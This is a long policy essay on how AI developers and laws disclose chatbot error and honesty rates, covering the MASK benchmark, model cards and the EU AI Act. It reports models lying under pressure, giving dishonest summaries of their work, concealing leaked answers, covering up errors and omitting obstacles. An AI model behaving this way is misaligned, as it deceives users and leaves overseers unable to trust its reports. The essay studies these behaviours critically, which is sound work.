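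*The MASK Benchmark* avoids this problem by comparing what a model asserts under pressure with what it believes. For each of the 1,500 examples, a person wrote a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, in a setting such as a press statement or a grant proposal. An automated process then derived a checkable proposition from the prompt, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). Separately, the model gets three neutral questions about the same proposition and, if it is a yes-or-no proposition, two indirect questions that check whether the belief is consistent. Another model extracts the position taken in each response.

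A model that answers "about 11%" when asked neutrally but writes "under 5%" in the press statement is lying, even though its belief is accurate. If it believed the figure was 4% and gave that answer both times, it would be honest but wrong. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated result in 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its earlier statement had been true, and its replies matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time.

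Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to score higher on accuracy but lower on honesty. The rank correlation with compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, where 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical. Other versions of the honesty score gave weaker correlations, so *The MASK Benchmark* does not conclude that larger models are less honest. It supports the more modest claim that honesty does not improve with scale. A smaller result also separates honesty from accuracy. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B, an old open model, by 12 points, although such an instruction can't teach a model any facts.

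Results since then suggest that what a developer does in training matters more than size:

- *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a 2026 replication, ran the test on seven newer models. Most of them sat on or below the old downward trend, but two were much more honest than it predicted and were also at or near the top for accuracy.
- *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that honesty differed widely between model families even at similar size and accuracy.
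- *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3%, while the other models it tested scored around 45%.
- *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a MASK score of 95.4%, level with the best earlier Claude models. The share of SimpleQA Verified questions answered correctly rose from about 46% to 70% over the previous best.

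The gpt-oss result contrasts with an earlier one, in which the smaller model in that family, gpt-oss-20B, had the worst hallucination rate of the 26 models in Stanford's list. The difference in size makes the comparison imperfect, but we would expect this contrast if bluffing on trivia and lying under pressure were separate faults.

MASK has gaps too. As the Norwegian case showed, it doesn't count pure guesswork as a lie. It doesn't count evasion either, so a model could score 100% by never committing to anything. *The MASK Benchmark* also treats lies of omission as evasion, although leaving out a decisive fact can mislead just as a false statement can.

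Its lie rates don't show how often models lie in ordinary conversation, either. Scale Labs, whose parent company helped build the test, notes that people collected the prompts adversarially against models from 2024, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts they kept therefore tended to be ones that got those models to lie.

People also disagree about what counts as lying. MASK builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios and doesn't check for it in each response. If a user asks for a false press statement and the model writes one, the public may be deceived, but the user isn't. Some people would call that dishonesty, and others would call it obedience to a bad instruction. The distinction matters for a law meant to protect users from a chatbot's falsehoods, because a high lie rate on MASK might mostly reflect models writing falsehoods that users asked for.

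### One model, four verdicts

If several tests measure the same quality, their results should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with the results of tests of something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes these requirements, convergent and discriminant validity, as the core of the original idea of construct validity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, shows that "honesty" tests can fall far short of them.

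| Test | What it examines | Mythos 5.1 compared with other Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audit | About 4,100 simulated investigations, scored for faults such as deceiving users, misreporting files and falsely claiming to have finished a task | Somewhat more honest, with fewer hallucinations |
| AA-Omniscience (public questions) | Right answers minus wrong ones, without search | Slightly below Mythos 5, within the margin of error, and ahead of the rest; fewer abstentions than Mythos 5, so more right and more wrong answers |
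| MASK (public questions) | Contradicting its own beliefs under pressure | Less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview |
| Leaked answers in coding tasks | Using an answer it found without telling the user | Did so 70.1% of the time, better than three other models and worse than three, though its gap with those three better ones could be chance |

A press officer could accurately quote the card's top row as evidence that the model had become more honest, and a critic could accurately quote the third row as evidence of the reverse. The results aren't contradictory, because the tests examine different behaviour, but they make it hard to defend a single number called "honesty". Establishing how the tests correlate in general would take results from many models, not just one.

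*Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game, where winning requires deceiving the other players. It found no statistically significant relation. Twelve models are too few to rule one out, and a model that refuses to lie in a press statement might reasonably bluff in a game whose rules call for it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a good MASK score predicts honesty in very different settings.

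Even scores from tests with the same name may not be comparable. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 57 per 100 questions when Anthropic ran AA-Omniscience, while Artificial Analysis lists 46 for Fable 5.1. Anthropic used the public questions, which Artificial Analysis has since replaced.

### Do regulators rely too much on accuracy?

Li and colleagues object to guidance from data protection authorities in Britain, Belgium and Sweden, and from two EU bodies, that treats accuracy as a main remedy for hallucination. Accuracy has its own legal meaning in EU data protection law, which is not the same as a test score. They argue that accuracy means agreement with a fixed set of reference answers, and that a response can mislead without contradicting any of them, for example by flattering the user or oversimplifying. They add, as part of their accuracy paradox, that greater trust in the model would make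 such faults more harmful.

The MASK results show accuracy rising with scale while honesty does not, which supports the first half of this argument better than Li and colleagues' own examples do. The claim about trust is harder to assess because it is a prediction about users, and benchmarks don't measure whether people check less as models improve. The criticism of regulators also seems somewhat overdone. By Li and colleagues' own account, the Swedish authority's measures include confidence thresholds and human review, which are aimed at overconfidence and blind trust. Several of the faults they list can also be tested. Anthropic's audit, for example, scores sycophancy and important omissions. Li and colleagues don't oppose better accuracy, and their argument works best as a case for publishing other kinds of results alongside accuracy scores.

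The main reply to these criticisms is that a flawed measure can be useful if people apply it the same way each time. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy will still show a five-kilo gain. Despite having all the faults described above, MASK detected a real change for the worse in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran the public questions on successive models, saw the score drop, and looked into why. The model had become more willing to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when its instructions called for them. Its written reasoning identified the claims as false and treated them as low-harm.

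With the 904 prompts in that comparison, a score near 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so a five-point fall would be hard to attribute to chance. But the reply depends on the scale's error staying the same. It fails if a developer trains on the test, or if somebody changes the questions or the grading between readings. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, for instance, has a section on "MASK-Rectified", and a score from a modified test can't be safely compared with an ordinary MASK score without checking what changed. The scale also becomes less useful near its top, because models that score 95% have little room to show improvement.

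Developers can use doubts about a test's validity to excuse bad results. xAI, the company behind Grok, had set itself a limit of 50% for dishonesty on MASK. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post, the company released Grok Code Fast 1 about a week after publishing the policy, with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result did not raise serious concerns because people would use the model for coding rather than as a general assistant. This argument about construct validity has some merit, since coding agents seldom write press statements, but they can still hide where an answer came from or claim to have run tests that they never ran. xAI had chosen both the test and the limit itself, and if MASK was the wrong test for this model, it needed a better one.

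### What a published rate can support

Factuality scores are safest to use for comparing models on the same test, when the gap is large. On AA-Omniscience, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 gives about 22. A few bad reference answers would not close that gap. The scores also bear on honesty to some extent. Carbon gives wrong answers to 11% of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with about 69% for Fable 5.1. It also gets most questions right, so it isn't just refusing everything. Carbon appears to be better at declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge, which is part of not overstating one's confidence. To confirm this, a tester would need to record how confident each model was in each answer and whether the answer stated that confidence.

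The same figures don't show that Carbon is less likely to lie when a customer pushes it to. A buyer would want a test like MASK for that. They also don't show that 22% of what Fable 5.1 tells its users is false, because the test questions are not a sample of what users ask. A hospital that wants to know how often the model misstates a dose would have to test it on questions from its own nurses, in the nurses' own wording, with the search tools the model will have on the ward.

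## What do developers already publish?

Most of what developers publish about their models' errors appears in model cards, which began as a voluntary practice. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. Makers of electronic components already supplied datasheets showing how a part performs under different conditions, but people choosing a machine-learning model had nothing comparable.

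### From two pages to 319

Under the proposal, developers would explain why they chose a measure of performance, give its margin of error, break the results down by the groups and conditions that might affect them, and preferably make the test data available to outsiders. For systems that sort things into categories, Mitchell and colleagues recommended publishing every type of error, because different errors matter to different people. For example, the operators of a surveillance system worry about missing a suspect, while the people under surveillance worry about false matches. The same reasoning supports publishing separate counts of a chatbot's correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

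Cards would also list the intended uses and warn against unsuitable ones. One suggested warning was "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (tokens are words or pieces of words). A last section would cover what the tests had left out. In the paper's sample card for a smile detector, when the software labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The maker of a photo app for pensioners would then know to retrain the detector or pick another one.

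But the cards have grown, because people use a chatbot for thousands of jobs rather than the one a smile detector does, and because developers now also test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for software engineers, Anthropic's card for those two models runs to 319 pages. Page 155 has a figure that any software team would want. In coding work, Fable 5 had a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. A long card may still have little on factual errors. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on hallucinations consists of two paragraphs and a chart.

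### Three developers compared

The table below uses OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1. For Google, it combines the scores Google DeepMind (2025) published for Gemini 3 Pro with the limitations section of its September 2026 card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality tests | Chats that users had flagged for factual errors | AA-Omniscience, plus honesty tests such as MASK | SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS suite |
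| Web search | Not specified | Off for AA-Omniscience | Off for SimpleQA Verified, on for FACTS Search |
| Abstentions shown | No | Yes | Not in the headline scores |
| Test open to outsiders | No | Yes, the public questions | Partly |
| Failure modes a user could act on | Some, such as false reports of finished coding work | Some, such as using leaked answers without telling the user | One general line about hallucinations |

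OpenAI reports how often a response contains any factual error, and how often it repeats the error the user complained about. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both. OpenAI warns that it chose cases prone to hallucination, so error rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

Real chats make a more realistic test than a quiz, but the comparison may favour the new model. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 10% of chats wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both are tested only on chats the old model got wrong, the old model will tend to fail again, while the new one will fail only about 10% of the time. How much this favours Astra depends on how many of the chats came from Sol. OpenAI says only that they came from "prior models", and outsiders can't rerun the test to find out.

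Anthropic's figures are easier to use because they include abstentions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives that model's results on a test called 100Q-Hard as 60.1% correct and 12.9% unsure. If all the other responses were wrong, the model gave wrong answers to 27% of all questions, or about 31% of those it attempted. Google's headline figure for Gemini 3 Pro was 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, which doesn't show how much of the remaining 27.9% was wrong answers and how much was abstentions.

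Google's documentation is weakest in describing failure modes. The Gemini 3.8 Flash card warns that the model "may exhibit some of the general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations", and refers readers to the previous card for more. That card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), refers them to the one before it for the model's architecture. Google Cloud gives business customers a slightly better warning that Gemini models can be overconfident in situations that are rare in their training data. The employer who asked a chatbot about the Norwegian applicant might have inferred from this that a private individual is such a case. A card in the spirit of the original proposal would advise against relying on the model for facts about private people.

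A developer's error rate may not apply to a downloadable model, because whoever runs the model chooses its instructions and decides whether it can search. Meta's preparedness report on its Code World Model, a downloadable model for programming, includes honesty scores from MASK, which are not factual error rates.

### Do the tests stay the same?

OpenAI used its test of user-flagged chats again in two documents from October 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. But AIgazine, a news site, reported that the December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 had used a different test, with prompts designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Only the older test could estimate how often everyday answers were wrong, so readers can't tell from the cards whether that rate rose or fell between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

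Anthropic reported AA-Omniscience results for Mythos Preview, and its card for Mythos 5.1 compares that model with Mythos 5 on the same test. Three successive Mythos models therefore have results on this test, though Artificial Analysis has since replaced the questions. Google DeepMind reported that SimpleQA Verified scores rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It also reported that the error rate fell by 55% on the part of FACTS that allows search and by 35% on the part that tests stored knowledge.

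Rerunning an old model next to a new one is a good way to keep the comparison fair when a test changes. But OpenAI acknowledges that the scores it publishes for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so they can differ from the figures in the original cards.

### Late cards, corrected cards and silence

In July 2023 Google and other leading developers promised the White House that they would publish a report with every major model that went beyond the state of the art. Each report was to include "significant limitations in performance". On 9 April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April.

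The card did not satisfy Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert whom Fortune interviewed. He thought its lateness and missing safety results suggested that Google hadn't finished testing. But he said Google might instead have finished and be holding back the results until the model was available to everyone, since it still called this version a preview. As in Polinsky and Shavell's model, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had bad results or no results.

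Silence about factuality is even harder to interpret, because a developer can have good reasons for dropping a test. For example, OpenAI said in the Astra card that it had retired two of its tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Without that explanation, a reader might reasonably have suspected that the scores had got worse.

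Developers also change cards after release. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 19 days after publishing the card, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anthropic corrected its Fable 5 card after two days because several charts had named the wrong model and one result had the wrong effort setting. Both companies listed the changes at the front, where a hospital that had relied on the first HealthBench figures could find them. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a web page listing the company's cards, has only one date for each model, so a customer can't tell from the date whether an error rate has changed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it is 27 June 2025, although there were also versions from 16 April and 9 May.

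### The Transparency Index

The best-known attempt to score developers' openness is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Its researchers check companies' disclosures against 100 indicators, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, which covers 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

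*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the ten developers in the index's first edition, in October 2023, scored 37 on average. The average rose to 58 in 2024, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, according to AICatNews' summary of that paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

The drop in the average score from 58 to 40 is weak evidence of how much more the leading companies may be hiding, because the researchers added indicators and made several existing ones stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and two of these, xAI and Midjourney, came last, which lowered the average regardless of any change at the other companies. FoxxeLabs treats the drop as proof that the leading companies are hiding more, and some of them may be.

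IBM came first with Granite 3.3, a downloadable model. DeepSeek and Alibaba also offer models for download, but neither submitted a report, so developers who let people download a model evidently don't always document how it behaves.

The overall score is a poor guide to what a company discloses about factual errors. The original indicators also covered subjects such as the wages that developers pay for data labour, so a company could gain many points without publishing any error rates.

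### Why publish bad news?

Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to publish model cards partly because cards help customers find the right model. There is some evidence that publishing a card brings a commercial reward. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. But this doesn't show that developers are rewarded for admitting faults in their cards.

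Developers do admit faults, including some that bear directly on honesty:

- OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models that, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relates, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.
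- Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour by its models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in the Fable 5.1 card.
- In September 2026 OpenAI described six incidents in which its models had covered up errors or invented data, and explained how it would report later ones, according to Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*.

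Outsiders can only infer why companies publish unflattering results. Third parties such as Artificial Analysis will test a popular model anyway, so a developer gains little by hiding a bad quiz score. Admitting a fault can also make the flattering results around it more believable. Mowshowitz often criticises OpenAI's models harshly, but he gave the company credit for plainly reporting that its new ones had become easier to jailbreak (to trick into giving forbidden help). Bad news is also easier to publish alongside good news. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported a marked improvement in hallucination and a slight rise in "wet blanket" responses, which are needlessly discouraging or moralising.

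These incentives are weakest for faults that only the developer can see. OpenAI could use its records of ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often everyday answers contain a factual error. No outside tester can produce that estimate, so a company that withheld it would not be exposed by someone else's figure.

### What a mandate would add

A mandate would help most by taking the choice of test away from developers. Customers could then compare GPT-6 Astra with Gemini 4 on the same questions, with the same search setting and with abstentions counted separately, which today's cards don't allow. Developers would have to retest the previous model whenever the test changed, publish results on the day of release and log every correction. A missing figure would also be much easier to interpret, because omitting it would break the rules.

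The results would need to be public to help the employer in the Norwegian case. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that both voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly concern confidential disclosure. A confidential report might help a regulator decide whom to investigate, but it wouldn't help an employer judge when to distrust an answer.

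A standard form would probably miss faults nobody thought to ask about, such as a model's habit of not reporting obstacles it ran into. Developers now disclose some of these faults voluntarily, but they might stop if their lawyers treated the required items as a complete list. A safer form would set a minimum and leave room for developers to report other faults.

A mandate alone would not make the figures trustworthy. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and doubted that standardisation could prevent misleading results in the near term. They also recommended third-party audits. A law that set the questions but let each developer run the test and grade the answers would still rely on the developer's integrity.

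## What does the law require developers to publish?

European law comes closest to making developers disclose error rates, but its requirements depend on the type of product, and they are usually weaker for a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells software for screening job applicants will have to declare the software's accuracy. The company that built the general-purpose model inside that software has to document the model's size, training data and energy use, but not necessarily how often it gets facts wrong. In the United States, a bill in Congress would require benchmark results, while the best-known state laws cover other matters, such as training data and catastrophic risks.

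### High-risk systems

The Act directly requires only high-risk systems to be accurate. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if its use is on a list that covers areas such as education, law enforcement and public services, or if it belongs to a product, such as an MRI scanner, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law.

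The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their life. Under paragraph 3, the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower the accuracy or create risks and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people.

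These duties apply to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider also keeps a longer technical file, where it must justify its choice of metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that most providers may assess their own compliance, though some products need an outside body to do it.

Providers give the instructions to the deployer, the business or agency that uses the system. The 2024 text of the Act also requires providers of most listed systems to enter their instructions in a public EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing. A rejected job applicant who knew which screening software the employer used could therefore look up its declared accuracy.

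The law is harder to apply to the employer who typed the Norwegian's name into ChatGPT. The Act classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, marketing and technical documentation. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, so it probably doesn't have to declare ChatGPT's accuracy for hiring. Under Article 25, however, a business that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become its provider. An employer that made ChatGPT part of its recruitment process might then have to declare the accuracy of a model it didn't build or test.

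### What is an "appropriate" level?

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy score and names no metric, so providers have to choose both. When the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards, it said that accuracy means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, not the statistical measure of the same name.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide that work into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. They argue that each choice involves a value judgement about which errors matter. Their example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An app could truthfully advertise 99.8% accuracy without detecting a single case, because hardly anyone in the general population has melanoma.

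Suppose three detectors each screen 100,000 people, of whom 200 have melanoma:

| Detector | Melanomas found | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 200 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Y | 180 | 20 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Z | 195 | 5 | 6,000 | 94.0% |

Ranking the detectors by accuracy exactly reverses their ranking by number of cancers found. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, which almost nobody would defend if a provider stated it openly. Detector Y finds 180 more cancers than X but raises 1,000 more false alarms, so it is better for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than about six false alarms.

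Choosing between Y and Z is much harder. Z finds 15 more cancers but raises 5,000 more false alarms, or 333 for each extra cancer. A hospital with plenty of dermatologists might choose Z, while one with a six-month waiting list might reasonably choose Y, because the false alarms would delay treatment for other patients. The Act doesn't settle which hospital is right. Some people would also object to this calculation because it assumes that a patient's death can be traded against a health service's efficiency.

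Combining the metrics into a single score tends to hide how the developer weighed missed cancers against false alarms. The F-score, a version of which OpenAI uses for its SimpleQA quiz, combines the share of cancers found with the share of alarms that are correct. A developer can adjust the weight of each part, but because the formula is not linear, an outsider would struggle to work out that trade-off from the score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider it more transparent to report each metric separately, though the provider must still judge what minimum to accept for each one.

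Providers have to make similar decisions about the test data. A provider can include the right proportions of women and of black patients in its test images and still have too few black women to tell whether the software works for them. If there are several photographs of each patient, the provider also has to decide whether to keep them together. Doing so gives a better estimate of how the software will perform on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the test set in other ways.

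Accuracy is fairly easy to measure for melanoma software because each image has a label to check the software's answer against. Measuring it for a chatbot that answers students' questions about university admissions requires further decisions, such as whether "I don't know" counts as an error and whether inventing a deadline is worse than leaving one out. In the earlier 100-question example, Model A's provider could declare a higher accuracy than Model B's, though Model A gave four times as many false answers. Both declarations would seem to meet the wording of Article 15(3). Article 13 might require Model A's provider to reveal more if it knew that the model's guessing created a risk.

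### Unfinished standards and a postponement

The Act relies on benchmarks and harmonised standards to make the accuracy rule more definite. Article 15(2) directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was developing such benchmarks. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that does so is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement.

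The accuracy standard, prEN 18229-2, was still a draft in early 2026. It should cover how to select, measure and validate metrics, and what to document. The standards bodies were also preparing separate technical reports on language tasks and computer vision. The finished standard probably won't specify how many errors are too many. European standards bodies usually avoid such questions, and no single threshold would suit both a melanoma detector and an exam marker.

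The EU then delayed the duties themselves. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by another law firm, Cobalt, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment, credit checks and education. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which would include the melanoma detector if it counts as a medical device. Once the rules apply, national authorities will be able to impose fines of up to €15 million.

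Cobalt attributes the delay to unfinished standards, guidelines and assessment systems. That is a good reason to postpone a duty to reach an "appropriate" level, since a provider can't easily tell what will satisfy the authorities. It is a weaker reason to postpone the declaration in Article 15(3), because a company can state its metric and score without knowing what score the law will eventually require. Early declarations might have helped the people writing the standards by showing them what providers measure now.

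### General-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but they are vaguer about errors. Article 53(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation that includes the model's evaluation results, and Annex XI lists the minimum contents. The annex's first section applies to every provider and requires details such as the model's architecture, training methods, data, computing power and energy use. Evaluation results appear only in the second section, which applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose failures could affect society as a whole.

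Article 53 therefore seems to require evaluation results from every provider, while the annex requires them only from providers of the most powerful ("systemic-risk") models. The annex sets a minimum, so Article 53 probably requires every provider to keep the results of any evaluations it has run. But neither text requires a factuality evaluation. Even for systemic-risk models, the annex lets providers choose their tests, so a provider could describe its coding and cyberattack evaluations in detail and include nothing on hallucination.

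Businesses that build products on someone else's model get a separate set of information, which under Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act is supposed to give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the model's intended tasks, licence, input formats and training data, but not evaluation results. Under the high-risk rules, a start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model will have to declare the tool's accuracy, but the minimum list doesn't entitle it to the underlying model's error rates. It would have to run its own tests or ask for the figures in its contract.

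Most providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply either document unless the model poses systemic risk. This exemption could easily cover a small downloadable model like OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, no matter how often it hallucinates.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with these rules. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, with fields for the model's release, architecture, inputs and outputs, licence, uses, training process, data, computing power and energy consumption. The form has no field for evaluation results or hallucination, so a company could complete it without recording that its model invents facts about private individuals. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing the information in the form but doesn't require them to.

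The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires companies to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the chapter lists a tendency to hallucinate among the traits that could contribute to one. Hallucinated medical advice that reached millions of people might count as a systemic risk, but an invented story about one Norwegian almost certainly wouldn't, however badly it damaged him.

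| EU document | What it must contain about errors | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (high-risk systems) | Accuracy levels, metrics and known limits | Deployers, and the public for most listed uses |
| Technical file (high-risk systems) | Expected accuracy, overall and for relevant groups, with reasons for the metrics | Authorities and any outside assessor |
| Technical documentation (general-purpose models) | Evaluation results, itemised only for systemic-risk models | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
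| Information for businesses building on a model | No error rate or evaluation result on the minimum list | Those businesses |
| Model Documentation Form (signatories of the code) | No field for either | Authorities on request, with some parts for businesses building on the model |
| Safety report (signatories with systemic-risk models) | Errors only where they bear on a systemic risk | The AI Office, with a public summary where needed to address the risk |

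The duties in the first two rows don't apply yet, so someone using a chatbot today to check a tax rule has no EU document that must state how often the chatbot is wrong. They have to rely on whatever the developer chose to put in its model card.

### A benchmark bill in Congress

The closest US counterpart is the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), a House bill from Representative Don Beyer. The March 2026 text would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to write disclosure rules within a year. The rules would start to apply 90 days later. They would cover companies whose models have more than 10 million monthly users, used more than 10^26 operations in training, or meet either of two other tests.

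Section 2(b)(7) would require information on how a model performs on "public or industry standard benchmarks", regardless of whether the company or an auditor ran the tests. The company would also have to describe the model's precautions in situations where it is more likely to give inaccurate or harmful information. The bill names 12 subjects where this risk is higher, including health, elections, education, hiring, and loan or housing decisions.

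This is more specific than Annex XI, and it would apply to ordinary chatbots. But general benchmarks don't necessarily measure factual errors. A developer might publish its mathematics and programming scores, and the bill itself wouldn't require it to add AA-Omniscience or count abstentions. Much would depend on whether the FTC specified the test and its conditions in detail or only repeated the bill's wording. The FTC would have to review the rules every year, so it could replace a benchmark that had become too easy.

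The FTC would also decide which information the public sees, because the bill separates what companies submit to the agency from what they publish. Companies would have to publish the public information in one format that consumers can understand and another that computers can read, and some of it would appear on a central FTC website. A hospital could then compare several models without searching through long system cards. Developers could still use their system cards to comply if the cards contained everything the rules required.

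A company that broke the bill's rules would face the same penalties as one that broke an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. The bill doesn't give individuals a right to sue, so a victim of a false statement couldn't use it to claim damages. It also exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the term. OpenAI lets anyone download gpt-oss-20B but hasn't released the model's training data, so lawyers could argue about whether it is exempt.

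### New York's vetoed warning

A much simpler bill, the New York State Senate's *A. 3411--B*, would have required the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system to display a clear notice on its interface that the outputs might be inaccurate. Both houses passed it almost unanimously, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

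The bill originated in a 2024 incident in which Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including the bill's two sponsors, Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez. A notice would not have corrected the allegations, but it might have made readers less likely to believe them.

A notice also can't help anyone choose between models, since Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 would have carried the same warning despite the large gap between their error rates on AA-Omniscience. ChatGPT already displays a warning, so the bill would have changed nothing for its users. It would have made more difference to Grok's users, because Campbell says Grok's warning is in the terms of service, not on the screen where people type.

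Hochul objected that the bill treated every generative system alike and would have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, which might violate free-speech protections. Trade groups representing companies including OpenAI and Meta had also raised constitutional objections, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association lobbied her on the bill. Her objection has some merit for a program that makes cartoons, but very little for a chatbot that answers questions about real people. Vanel hopes to agree on a compromise in 2027, and a version limited to systems that people use for information would address much of her objection.

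Two better-known state laws address dangers other than ordinary factual errors. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its intended uses and supported languages, but the report needn't include error rates. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires safety plans and reports of threatening incidents within 72 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025).

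### Can the government compel a company to publish its error rate?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies have this protection too, so a developer could argue that a law requiring it to publish error rates forces it to convey the government's message about its product.

Courts apply stricter or looser tests to such arguments. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it, and laws seldom pass. Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for restrictions on commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit. A looser test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. It allows the government to require disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information about a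 product or service, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome.

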